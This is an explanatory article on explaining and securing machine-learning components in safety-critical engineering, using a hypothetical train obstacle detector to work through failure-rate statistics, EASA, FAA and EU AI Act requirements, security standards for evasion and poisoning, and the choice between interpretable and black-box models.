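# Explaining and securing machine-learning components in safety-critical engineering

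## What has to be assured when a machine-learning component can cause harm

In an engineered system, a machine-learning component is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of rules a programmer wrote. Engineers are putting such components into aircraft, trains, spacecraft, vehicles, medical devices and industrial plant, often for tasks where nobody can write adequate rules, such as recognising a person in a camera image. The component usually includes more than the trained model. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, treats the model, its hardware and the data processing before and after it as one unit, and sets safety targets for that unit.

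If a wrong output can injure someone, developers have to show beforehand that the system is acceptably safe and secure for its stated use. Assurance is the engineering term for confidence, justified by evidence, that a system meets this requirement. To achieve it, developers have begun to use tools that explain what a component does and tools that protect it against deliberate attack.

The example throughout is a camera-based obstacle detector on a train. A forward-facing camera sends images to a neural network, a model built from many simple arithmetic units whose numerical weights are adjusted during training. The network labels each image "obstacle" or "clear". Other software combines these labels over successive images, and a confirmed obstacle triggers an alarm or the brakes. The detector is hypothetical, and the figures given for it below only illustrate the arithmetic.

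### Why tracing code to requirements fails

McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, describe a strict order for developing conventional safety-critical software. Engineers define requirements, design the software, write the code and then test it piece by piece as they assemble it, refining the safety requirements at each stage. In civil aviation, developers working to the software standard DO-178C trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it and each piece of code back to a requirement. If a reviewer finds code with no matching requirement, it may perform a function nobody intended.

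Suppose the train detector must recognise a person lying across the rails in rain. The program that runs the network is a general routine for multiplying and adding numbers, and it would be much the same if the network looked for faulty welds. The weights make it a detector of people, and no reviewer can pick out the ones that correspond to "lying down" or "rain". *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), a comparison of aviation certification with AI governance, locates the problem here, because the training process and the weights have replaced source code and the requirements document specifies neither. Code coverage, the share of the code that tests exercise, also stops being a useful measure, because a single image can run through nearly all of a network's code without showing how the network will handle the next one. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Lefebvre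 Renard, Lébé and colleagues at the train manufacturer Alstom, notes that international guidance from 2024 already treats such metrics as inapplicable.

*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* also blames non-determinism, meaning that a network may answer the same input differently on different occasions. For these components that is mostly wrong. As Pai points out, a model that stops learning after training is a fixed function. If the detector misses a person in one particular image, it will miss that person every time it receives that image. Chance affects only how often such images turn up, which depends on the model's surroundings. Pai therefore defines the probability of failure as the summed probability of all the inputs on which the model is wrong. The failure rate depends on both the model and its surroundings. If the train moves from open country to a line full of tunnels, the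 rate can change even though the model's weights do not. This is why engineers state the conditions under which a component is designed to work, called its operational design domain.

The old approach survives almost intact in one situation, aircraft collision avoidance, where the wanted behaviour already exists in full as an enormous table of the best advice for each combination of positions and headings. The table is too big for current avionics, so researchers compress it into a neural network. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, did this for two simplified open-source systems, ran the network on every entry, and stored the entries it got wrong in a small lookup table that overrides it. Their best networks reproduced at least 97% of the data, and the combined system matches the specification at every entry in the table, though the check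 does not cover situations that fall between entries. Nobody can do the same for the train, because there is no table of all images that contain a person on the track.

For everything else, assurance has to shift towards the data. Soudain's *Concept Paper*, published as guidance by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in March 2024, proposes "learning assurance", a set of planned checks that the data are correct and representative and that the trained model performs well enough on inputs it was not trained on. EASA (2026) still describes learned behaviour as hard to capture by passing requirements down from system to part.

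### How rare a dangerous failure has to be

Railway engineers grade safety functions by safety integrity level, from 1 to 4. Each level has a tolerable hazard rate, the highest rate of dangerous failures per hour that the railway will accept for the function. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues list the rates below, and the last column converts them into years for a single unit running continuously.

| Safety integrity level | Tolerable hazard rate (per hour, per function) | Average time between dangerous failures |
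|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years |

On the Copenhagen Metro, the interlocking, which keeps trains off conflicting routes, is a level 4 function, and vehicle door management is level 3.

Lefebvre Renard and colleagues compare these rates with the 80–99% accuracy that AI models typically aim for, and conclude that the models fall short. They are surely right that the models fall short, but the figures can't be compared directly, because accuracy is based on wrong answers per image and a hazard rate on dangerous events per hour. At ten images a second, the train detector handles 36,000 images an hour, so 99% accuracy means 360 wrong answers an hour. Few of those would be dangerous, because the software behind the network requires the same result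 from several images.

Pai works through this conversion for an aircraft system that uses a camera to spot "no entry" signs while taxiing. The software looks at windows of twelve images and confirms a sign once enough of them contain a detection. Pai starts from a tolerated failure rate of 10⁻³ per flight hour, takes a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per flight for the learned component from an earlier safety analysis, and derives from that limit how often the network may miss a sign in a single image. The train case is harder for two reasons. First, combining images helps much less when misses are correlated, and the network may well miss a person in dark clothes on dark ballast in all twelve images. Second, the aircraft system is only a backup to a pilot who is looking out of the window, so the tolerated failure rate it starts from is 100,000 times the highest rate allowed at level 4.

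### What failure-free testing can show

Suppose the developers want to demonstrate by testing alone that the detector's rate of dangerous failure is below 10⁻⁸ per hour. If failures arrive at random at a constant rate λ, the chance of running for *t* hours without one is e^(−λt). For 95% confidence, the test has to be so long that a detector with a rate of exactly 10⁻⁸ would get through it cleanly only one time in twenty:

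e^(−10⁻⁸ × t) = 0.05, so t = ln(20) / 10⁻⁸ ≈ 3 × 10⁸ hours

At 8,760 hours a year, this is about 34,000 years. The table in Ladkin and Littlewood's *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (2015) gives the same figure, and 4.6 × 10⁸ hours for 99% confidence. A thousand trains running day and night would need 34 years to accumulate the hours. One dangerous failure during that time would raise the required total by more than half.

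Replaying recorded images to the train detector faster than real time would be a form of accelerated testing. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli found that accelerated testing makes the test time practical only for systems that receive inputs slowly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time for their example is 1.32 years with one input a day, but over a million years with ten inputs a second. Computing has become much cheaper since they wrote, and processing power may no longer be the obstacle for the train detector. But 3 × 10⁸ hours at ten images a second is about 10¹³ images, and someone would have to collect them in the proportions the railway will produce and know the right answer for each.

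Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the calculation holds only if testers detect every failure and if inputs in future use follow exactly the same distribution as the test inputs. They describe a developer who assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS at all. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working as intended. A new camera or an unusually snowy winter could likewise invalidate the detector's test hours without anyone noticing. Retraining raises a further difficulty because it produces a different function. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, saw the same problem in ordinary bug fixes. The only way they could find to be confident that a fix had introduced no new fault was to run the software for a long time again.

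Littlewood and Strigini also argue that an observer who starts with no other knowledge and sees a system run for 1,000 hours without failure should give even odds that it will survive the next 1,000. Claiming much more requires other evidence, and they were not optimistic about that either. If a development method has succeeded on ten projects out of ten, their formula gives it an 11/12 chance, or about 92%, of succeeding on the eleventh. Proofs can contain errors, and they apply to a formal description of the product, which may not match the actual product. Combining several kinds of evidence helps, but in their estimate not dramatically.

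Developers of conventional software mostly don't have to show how likely it is to fail. Pai explains that aviation's software guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities and call instead for a rigorous development process, with more rigour where failure would be worse. Littlewood and Strigini thought this exemption unreasonable. It cannot be extended to learned components on the same terms, because the development process assumes traceable code. Engineers are therefore looking for evidence about how the model works internally and how it behaves under hostile conditions, and for ways to limit the damage when it is wrong.

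For now, the most critical functions largely do without learned components, though this differs between sectors. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues report that railways currently apply AI only where safety does not depend on it, and do not use it, for example, to detect obstacles on the track. In aviation, Christensen and colleagues find that developers have fitted machine learning into conventional assurance for some applications up to level C, the middle of five levels, including a runway-sign classifier. Under the guidance in Soudain, EASA would not initially accept learned items at the two levels above that; EASA opened a consultation on a proposed new issue of the guidance in June 2026. Medicine looks more permissive. According to the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), machine learning is already common in medical imaging and diagnosis, but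 there it advises a practitioner who remains responsible for the patient. A level 4 railway function, by contrast, has to be safe without a person there to catch its mistakes.

### What explanation and security mean

People use "explainability", "interpretability" and "transparency" almost interchangeably. Kotowski, Wilczyński and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Explainable and Secure AI for Space Mission Operations*, separate them in a way that suits engineering:

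- **Explainability** is the ability to give people understandable reasons for a component's outputs or behaviour. A heat map of the pixels that led the detector to report an obstacle is an attempt at this.
- **Interpretability** is the degree to which a person can directly understand how the model works. A small decision tree has a lot of it, and the detector's network very little.
- **Transparency** is openness about how developers built, trained and operate the system, for instance which lines and what weather the training footage covered.

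EASA's definition of explainability adds that the information must be reliable and appropriately timed. When a driver has a few seconds to brake, whether an explanation is useful may depend on its timing.

Kotowski and colleagues make a similar distinction for security. Security of AI means protecting the model itself against manipulation, theft and other external threats. It fails, for example, if someone attaches a printed pattern to an object on the track so that the detector misses the object. Using AI for security means, for example, running a model to detect intruders in the railway's computer network. Safety against accidental failure concerns unintended harm, such as harm caused by snow covering the lens.

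Test hours provide evidence only about accidental failures. If an image that causes a failure would appear by chance once in a million years, it adds almost nothing to the failure rate as Pai defines it, but an attacker who discovers that image can put it in front of the camera at any time.

### Who needs an explanation, and for what

EASA's guidance distinguishes four groups that need explanations. McDermid and colleagues add when each group needs them and whether the explanations concern the whole model or a single output. For the train detector, this gives roughly the following.

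| Who | What for | When | About what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Finding errors, bias and weak spots, and fixing them | During development | The whole model and single outputs |
| Assessor or regulator | Deciding whether to approve the system | Before deployment | The whole model and its training data |
| Operator (driver or remote supervisor) | Deciding whether to act on an alarm | Together with the output | The single output |
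| Accident investigator | Finding the cause and preventing a repeat | After the event | The single output, then the whole model |

McDermid and colleagues compared two neural networks that predict whether an intensive-care patient will be ready to come off a ventilator within the hour. The networks were almost equally accurate (86.5% and 87.1%), but an attribution method, which scores how much each input feature contributed to the output, showed that they weighted the features differently. One network gave almost no importance to ethnicity, gender and age and relied more on things a clinician would consider, such as the depth of the patient's breaths, while the other gave noticeable importance to age and gender. McDermid and colleagues warn against concluding that the first network is therefore less biased, but an assessor could use the difference to ask the developer better questions.

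They are less hopeful about some operators, and doubt that explanations given during a drive would help the driver of an automated car in practice. They also hold that these methods describe what a model does without justifying it. For example, an investigator might use an explanation to find that the train detector failed to detect a track worker because the training footage contained nobody in that position. The people who chose the footage would still have to account for that gap.

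## What regulators and standards ask for on explanation and security

No developer can demonstrate "explainability" or "security" in general, so an assessor needs narrower claims, each with evidence that could have shown it to be false. The rules are the obvious place to look for such claims, and European aviation has an unusually detailed set. EASA has no power over railways, but most of what it asks of aircraft systems carries over to the train detector with little change.

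To use a rule in this way, the developer has to work out what claim it implies, what evidence would support that claim, and how good the result has to be. The last is usually the hardest to settle because regulators mostly leave it to the developer.

### Where the aviation rules stand

EASA sets out its detailed demands in Issue 02 of its concept paper, the March 2024 guidance on learning assurance. The guidance is not law, and EASA warns that following it does not guarantee approval. EASA can still apply the objectives to an individual certification project, and Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that it has already done so with several manufacturers. Every objective has a code, such as EXP-05 or IS-01. Many also have an "anticipated means of compliance", EASA's current view of how an applicant (the company seeking approval)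 could meet the objective.

Formal rules are to follow in two steps. On 10 November 2025, EASA published the first proposal, NPA 2025-07. An NPA (notice of proposed amendment) is draft regulatory text open to comment. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes this one as a set of general standards on assurance, human factors and ethics for AI that supports people in a task or shares the task with them. Comments closed in March 2026. As of September 2026, EASA had not yet responded to them or published the second proposal, which will apply the general standards to individual fields of aviation.

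In June 2026, EASA released Proposed Issue 03, a draft successor to the concept paper, and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), symbolic AI (reasoning over an explicit store of knowledge) and "advanced automation", where the human user may be remote or absent. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a commentary on its opening chapters, the draft keeps Issue 02's division between explanations for developers and explanations for users, and every application still needs a security assessment. It also introduces a "net safety benefit". If a system makes operations demonstrably safer overall, EASA may lower the system's required assurance level by one step, though never for the most catastrophic failures. EASA expects to scale its development explainability objectives mainly by criticality, so lowering the level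 could also reduce the explanation required. Until EASA settles both drafts, Issue 02 is the latest finished list, and applicants working from it should expect the wording and numbering to change.

Companies also need an agreed way to comply. A joint committee of EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, and its American counterpart SAE International is writing one, numbered ED-324/ARP6983. Its target date has slipped repeatedly. EUROCAE once gave 31 December 2025, and in August 2025 SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026, with a report on information security due the same day and supporting material due in mid-2027.

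Even if ED-324 is published on time, its first release would not cover the most critical systems. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain that it deals only with assurance levels C and D because the committee has not agreed on guidance for A and B. They add that EASA was worried about whether the standard would arrive in time to support its rulemaking. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* objects that neither ED-324 nor the NPA contains a criterion for judging whether the document governing an AI system is structurally complete. An applicant could therefore meet every listed requirement and have no way to test whether any are missing.

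### Explanations for engineers, assessors and investigators

EASA's objectives EXP-01 to EXP-09 serve people other than the end user. The right-hand column of the table applies them to the train detector.

| Objective | What the applicant has to do | For the train detector |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-01 | List who needs explanations, with their roles and expertise | Developer, safety assessor, accident investigator |
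| EXP-02 | State what each of them needs explanations for | The assessor wants to know whether the network reacts to people or to their surroundings |
| EXP-03 | Choose and document explanation methods for the model, its outputs or both | A heat map for each missed person in the test footage |
| EXP-04 | Give an indication of confidence in the output | A measured uncertainty with each "clear" label |
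| EXP-05 | Monitor whether inputs stay within the operational design domain | A warning when snowfall exceeds the stated limit |
| EXP-06 | Monitor whether outputs stay within performance limits | A warning when alarms multiply on an empty line |
| EXP-07 | Monitor whether confidence stays within its specified level | A warning when uncertainty stays high |
| EXP-08 | Record the results of this monitoring | A log of all three warnings |
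| EXP-09 | Record enough data to explain behaviour afterwards, and provide a way to retrieve it | Stored images, labels and driver actions |

EXP-05 illustrates how a rule can be turned into a claim to demonstrate, in this case that the system detects images outside the stated conditions. Testers could feed it footage from heavier snow than the specification allows and count how often it raises a warning. EASA does not specify what percentage is sufficient. For the related task of checking safety in service, it asks applicants to define the metrics, target values and thresholds themselves.

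The developer also has to know exactly where the stated conditions end. If the train detector's specification only mentions "light snow", nobody can tell whether a missing warning was an error. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) proposes a method for defining these conditions, and gives the lack of further guidance for developers as the reason.

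Only EXP-01 to EXP-03 concern explanation in the ordinary sense, and they are much looser than the objectives on recording. Under EXP-09, recording must start automatically by the time the system begins operating. The data must show the nature, time and severity of each deviation from expected behaviour, and let an investigator reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs. Aircraft need a memory unit that survives a crash and keeps its contents for long periods without power. An assessor can check all of this by inspecting the recorder and retrieving the data.

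EXP-03 offers nothing comparable. For networks that process images, EASA suggests methods such as saliency maps, which are heat maps of influential pixels, and finding the inputs that most strongly activate part of a network. But it calls this material illustrative and expects it to change with research, so a developer who produces saliency maps has documented a method without showing that it meets the need. Under EXP-02, the need includes supporting the "absence of unintended behaviours", which is hard to do with a saliency map because it explains only one output.

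EASA treats learning assurance as a prerequisite for explanation, and considers explanation impractical without confidence in the model's performance. It also acknowledges that its development process may not make a complex network transparent enough. Applicants may then change the system's architecture to compensate for incomplete coverage of the explainability objectives. For the train detector, this could mean adding a radar that detects obstacles by a different principle.

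The developer may also have to justify the explanation software. In September 2026 EASA set out when an approved organisation should qualify an AI-based tool, which means formally showing that the tool is fit for its purpose. Qualification may be unnecessary if somebody verifies the output fully and independently, but if a safety activity relies on unverified output, the organisation should qualify the tool in proportion to the risk. The output of explanation software is hard to verify, because testers usually have no known correct heat map to compare it with. A safety argument that relied heavily on heat maps would therefore probably need evidence about the software that draws them.

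### Explanations for the person using the system

EXP-10 to EXP-19 cover what EASA calls operational explainability, the information an end user needs about how the system reached its result. How much information EASA asks for depends on how the system and the user share the work.

EASA's lowest level, 1A, covers systems that sharpen a person's perception, such as a display that points out nearby aircraft. EASA considers the existing rules for cockpit design sufficient for these systems. A detector that only highlights obstacles on the driver's screen would probably fall into this level, and its developer would not have to give the driver any new kind of explanation. Specific objectives for explanation begin at level 1B, where the system helps a person choose what to do, and continue through level 2, where it acts under human oversight. At level 3B there is no end user, so nobody needs an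 explanation during operation. These objectives would therefore not apply to a driverless train with no supervisor, although the developer would still have to satisfy engineers, assessors and investigators.

Where the objectives apply, the applicant first decides which outputs need explaining (EXP-10) and then makes the explanations clear and unambiguous (EXP-11). EXP-12 is more demanding and requires explanations that let the recipient judge whether the system's decision or action is appropriate. EASA suggests including in the explanation the system's goal, the assumptions behind its training, the weight it gave to each factor and the source of its data.

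All that could easily overwhelm someone driving a train. Under EXP-13 and EXP-14, the amount of detail should therefore suit the user's expertise and the urgency of the situation, and users should be able to adjust it if the system allows customisation. EXP-15 and EXP-16 cover timing and explanations on request. For example, if a system can lower an aircraft's undercarriage, the crew should know before it does so, because the action changes how the aircraft performs. In a time-critical situation, however, EASA sees no need for, or benefit from, a real-time explanation. The user relies instead on their training in how the system works, which EASA calls "latent explainability". This applies to a train driver with a few seconds to brake, so the evidence for the detector would come largely from the driver's training and from explanations available after the event.

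EXP-17 states in a single sentence that the applicant should ensure that the explanation is valid, and EASA offers no means of compliance for it. This is a serious gap, since an explanation that is clear, well timed and wrong may do more harm than none. "Valid" could also mean either that the explanation matches what the network computed or that it gives the driver a good reason to act. Suppose the network reports an obstacle because of a shadow next to a person. A heat map that highlights the shadow is valid only in the first sense, and one that highlights the person is valid only in the second. The developer has to decide which kind of validity to claim before anyone can test it.

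The last two objectives are more practical. EXP-18 requires user training to include procedures for handling warnings about operating conditions and low confidence, and EXP-19 requires that users learn of unsafe conditions early enough to act.

EASA also rules out systems that could lead to overreliance. It considers reliance acceptable if the user can still oversee the system, and asks for tests to verify this. For the train detector, testers could insert wrong outputs in a simulator and count how many the drivers notice. EASA sets no minimum for this count either. A questionnaire showing that drivers trust the detector would be poor evidence that they can oversee it because, as EASA points out, an explanation that reports a malfunction will not increase trust, even though it may be what the driver needs.

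### What applicants have to show about attacks

Existing rules require aircraft manufacturers to assess security risks, with a focus on "intentional unauthorised electronic interaction" with aircraft systems. A printed pattern in front of a camera does not fit that description well, because the attacker never touches the electronics. EASA adds three objectives for machine learning.

In IS-01, EASA asks applicants to identify the security risks that affect safety, including those that machine learning introduces. It lists three kinds of attack to consider. In an evasion attack, someone alters an input so that the trained model gets it wrong. In a poisoning attack, someone tampers with the training data. In an "oracle" attack, someone feeds carefully chosen inputs to the model and studies the outputs. EASA warns against treating oracle attacks only as theft of intellectual property, because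 attackers can use what they learn to prepare an evasion or poisoning attack.

Under IS-02, the applicant documents how it will reduce each risk. EASA refers to a 2021 list of controls from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Under IS-03, the applicant then provides evidence that the chosen controls reduce the risks to an acceptable level. EASA expects a combination of analysis, security-oriented robustness testing and reviews. It names one technique, STRIP, as an example of how developers could check for poisoning before a model enters service.

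EASA acknowledges that it can rely little on such controls. Security of machine learning is still under study, and nobody has proved that any commonly recognised protection measure works in all cases. An applicant's initial protection may also degrade faster than it would for standard aviation technology. EASA concludes that designers should make these systems resilient and able to fail safely and securely under unforeseen attacks.

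For IS-03, this means the train developer can show only that a control worked against the patterns the testers tried. A new attack published a year later could make that result obsolete without any change to the train. The objective on failing safely is easier to support, because testers can simulate false camera output without knowing how an attacker would cause it, then check whether the rest of the train still behaves safely.

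EASA's separate "safety risk mitigation" is meant to compensate for gaps in explainability, such as an uninformative heat map, but not for gaps in the analysis that includes the security objectives. An applicant therefore cannot use it to make up for a missing threat analysis.

### The American approach

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has chosen to learn from individual projects before writing general rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one such project, a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins deliberately chose a low-criticality function (level D) in which the pilot makes every decision. The company and the FAA then agreed on what evidence would be sufficient, including test results for the finished network and a description of its training data, and recorded the agreement in an issue paper.

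In meetings with industry, the FAA has named six characteristics for which it expects every applicant to set requirements and provide evidence:

- **Precision:** how closely the model's output matches the expected output in the data.
- **Behaviour:** what the model does inside its operational design domain, and what it does outside.
- **Expected error:** a statistical measure of the error in use.
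- **Level of confidence:** a quantitative assessment of how good an output is.
- **Sensitivity:** how much the output changes when the input changes slightly.
- **Data completeness:** whether the data cover all valid inputs.

All six describe the trained model and its data, and none covers explanation. This reflects a disagreement about ED-324, which the FAA thinks puts too much weight on the development process and too little on evaluating what is finally installed in the aircraft. The FAA's roadmap still expects applicants to show that humans can understand *or* oversee a system's decisions. Under that wording, human oversight could be enough for a network like the train detector's, even if people can't understand its decisions.

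Sensitivity comes closest to a requirement on evasion attacks, but it is incomplete because a model can be stable under random noise and still fail on a small input change that an attacker has searched for. Like EASA, the FAA lets each project set the required values.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts similar demands into law for "high-risk" systems, which include many safety components of regulated products. Article 13 requires that deployers (the organisations that use a system) be able to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider's instructions must state the expected accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and, where applicable, include information relevant to explaining the output. Article 14 requires effective human oversight. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware that they may rely on it too much, and override or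 stop it.

Article 15 calls for an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. Providers have to publish accuracy figures, but the Act sets no minimum and names no explanation method. This is understandable, since the law covers recruitment software as well as safety-critical machines, but it means that the Act doesn't give developers a pass mark for the train detector.

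The Act as passed in 2024 applies to aircraft and trains indirectly, through their own sector laws. The EU must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it makes new rules under those laws. Article 108 sets this obligation for aviation, and EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response. A parallel article amends the directive on railway interoperability, so the train detector's developer will meet these requirements through railway rules.

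The timetable for the EU AI Act's main high-risk obligations has changed. They were originally due to apply from August 2026, and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, at the latest. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that the Council gave the amended rules final approval in June 2026. Project plans that still use the original dates need checking against the amended Act. For aircraft and trains, the dates of the sector rules matter more.

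### The draft standard on AI cybersecurity

Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (prEN 18282) is a draft European standard meant to show providers how to comply. The committee submitted it for comment in May 2026, with publication planned for 12 January 2027. If the EU later cites the finished standard in its Official Journal, products that follow it will count as meeting the corresponding part of the law. The draft does not have this status yet. It is written for high-risk systems under the Act, but providers of other systems may also use it, so a railway supplier could adopt it voluntarily.

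The draft covers five threats: data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks (such as copying a model by querying it) and the exploitation of flaws in the model. For each, it sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control the problem. Suppose someone attaches a printed pattern to an object on the track. Engineers could try to prevent the attack by training the network to be harder to fool, and detect it by checking for suspicious images. The train could respond by slowing down, and engineers could resolve the weakness by retraining the network. Control means limiting the consequences over time, for instance by never relying on the camera alone to determine that the line is clear.

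The definitions affect what a developer has to test. The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a small perturbation, but it defines evasion more broadly, as any attack that alters correct behaviour on particular inputs. A large, garish pattern therefore counts as evasion, and a developer who tests only faint pixel noise would miss it.

The testing clauses cover resistance to poisoning, adversarial inputs, confidentiality attacks and exploitation of the model. They also cover "red-team" exercises, in which testers play the attacker and may combine methods. One clause deals with the points in the life cycle that trigger testing, and another with assumptions about what the attacker knows. A test result means little without those assumptions, because someone with a copy of the network can search for weaknesses far more efficiently than someone who has only observed the train from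 outside.

The draft also has a clause on acceptance criteria and, according to its scope, provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure is adequate. A single figure for all systems seems unlikely because the required protection depends on a system's purpose, context and foreseeable misuse. The introduction states that nobody can eliminate every cybersecurity risk and that the standard does not guarantee protection against all possible attacks.

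The draft also lets a provider replace techniques that are "not reasonably attainable" with alternatives if it justifies them in the technical documentation. This is sensible while methods are immature, and it means a provider doesn't have to apply a technique designed for image networks to a system that works differently. But the provider is the first to judge what is attainable, so for a safety function, an assessor should ask for test results on the alternative as well as the justification.

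### Other standards and sectors

ISO/IEC TS 6254, *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability* (2025), covers a wider group of people than EASA does, including auditors, data providers and the people subject to a system's decisions. It gives guidance on methods for each stage of the life cycle, which could help the train developer justify a choice under EXP-03, but following that guidance would not prove that a particular explanation is true.

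ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety, sorts AI technologies by whether existing safety standards can cover them fully, only with additional methods, or not at all. Technical reports contain no requirements, and ISO and IEC planned TS 22440 to supply them.

The sectors differ mainly in how far they have got:

- **Cars:** ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, asks developers to support the safety of AI in road vehicles with a structured argument and evidence.
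- **Medical devices:** In draft guidance from January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration asked manufacturers to give users clear information about a device's AI and to address threats such as data poisoning and evasion.
- **Nuclear plant:** A study published by ONR, the UK's nuclear regulator, finds that current AI applications generally lack a specification of expected behaviour and make decisions in an opaque way, and that this makes hazard analysis very difficult.
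- **Military aircraft:** The UK's Military Aviation Authority, in a notice from MAA (2025), recommends that early applications use models that stay fixed after training and operate within a defined design domain.
- **Railways:** As Lefebvre Renard and colleagues report, railways keep AI out of safety functions for now. Anyone proposing the train detector for such a function would have to agree on the evidence with the assessor from the start.

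EASA's objectives also provide no method for converting explanation or attack results into the failure rates that safety engineers use. If 3% of the testers' altered images fool the train detector, engineers can't use the tolerable hazard rate to judge whether this is acceptable, because nobody knows how often a real attacker will try. The developer has to propose a limit and defend it. The table gives a starting list.

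| Demand | Evidence expected | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the model to engineers and assessors (EXP-01 to EXP-03) | Named audiences, stated needs, documented methods | EASA's methods are only illustrative |
| Show confidence and detect unsuitable conditions (EXP-04 to EXP-08) | Working monitors, thresholds, logs | The applicant sets the thresholds; little guidance on defining the conditions |
| Allow investigation afterwards (EXP-09) | Complete recordings that investigators can retrieve | Small, since an assessor can inspect the recorder |
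| Explain outputs to users (EXP-10 to EXP-19) | Clear, relevant and timely explanations; user training | No means of compliance for validity |
| Keep users able to oversee the system (EASA's rule on overreliance; Article 14) | Tests with users | No minimum share of errors that users must notice |
| Withstand attacks (IS-01 to IS-03; Article 15) | Threat analysis, controls, tests of the controls | No measure proved effective in all cases; "acceptable" and "appropriate" depend on the product |

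## Choosing and running an explanation method

EASA leaves the choice of explanation method to the applicant. The choice begins before training. The developer can train a model simple enough for a person to follow from input to output, or train one that nobody can follow and compute explanations for it afterwards, which are called post hoc explanations.

The right explanation method depends on the task, so here is a second hypothetical example alongside the train's camera. Suppose the railway also wants to predict wheel-bearing failures. A model receives three numbers for each bearing (vibration, temperature and load) and outputs the probability that it will fail within a month.

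### A readable model or a black box

The best-known case for readable models is Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). Rudin argues that a post hoc explanation can't match the model everywhere, because if it did, it would be a copy of the model and the original would be unnecessary. An explanation can also reproduce a model's outputs without reflecting how the model computes them. Rudin's example is a model that predicts from age and criminal record whether someone will be arrested again. Both correlate with race in the data, so an explanation based on race could reproduce the predictions quite accurately, even though the model never uses race.

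Rudin also argues that a readable model need not be less accurate, at least when the inputs are meaningful measurements. The CORELS algorithm produced a list of three rules for predicting rearrest from age, sex and number of past offences. On data from Broward County, Florida, the list's error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, a commercial score that needs more than 130 factors. In a project to predict electrical failures in New York, the algorithms Rudin's team tried differed by at most 1% in performance. Being able to read the results helped the team much more than the choice of algorithm, because it let them find errors in the data and correct false assumptions.

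These examples are persuasive for similar problems, but rearrest is hard to predict by any means, and a tie there says little about tasks where complex models are far ahead. Rudin's more general argument is that finite data usually allow many different models of nearly equal accuracy, and that a large set of such models probably includes a readable one. Finding it can be hard. CORELS looks for the rule list that minimises

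share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. CORELS found the best possible rule list for Broward County in under a minute, but Rudin accepts that such searches are often difficult and that experts in each field have to define what counts as readable.

Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, writing about railways, similarly hold that, for now, the only safe way to be sure of an explanation is to use a model that is interpretable by design, such as a linear regression or a decision tree. This is good advice for the bearing model, which has three meaningful inputs. Its developer should first train a small decision tree and measure how much less accurate it is. Rudin proposes requiring organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives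 are, but an assessor can ask for these figures even without such a law.

For the train's camera, though, a short list of rules about pixels would be useless, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. McDermid and colleagues respond to the case for readable models by arguing that such models are less powerful than many other kinds and might not do the job well enough. They think developers have to trade performance against explainability, and that a readable model is the main option only if understanding the model is essential.

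Rudin concedes that deep learning brought major gains in vision, and offers prototype networks as a compromise. During training, such a network selects parts of training images as typical of a class, such as the head of a blue jay. It then classifies a new image by adding up how closely its parts resemble these prototypes. Rudin reports that prototype networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were derived from. A person can check how the similarities are added up, but not why two parts are rated as similar, because an ordinary, unreadable network still computes the similarity. *Birds look like cars* (2025) demonstrates this weakness with a manipulated prototype network that identifies bird species with 85% accuracy by comparing them to pictures of cars.

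B-cos networks build explanation in more deeply by replacing the usual calculation in each layer with one that pushes the weights to align with the input features that matter. According to *COMIX* (2025), they remain competitive on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. But *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025) describes scalable designs with competitive accuracy as "still in their infancy".

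A deep network with post hoc explanations therefore remains the realistic choice for the camera, though the software that combines the network's labels over successive images can consist of a few readable rules. Post hoc explanations also help find mistakes. Rudin mentions a medical network that had learned to rely on the word "portable" printed on X-ray images, and grants that even a post hoc explanation would have exposed this.

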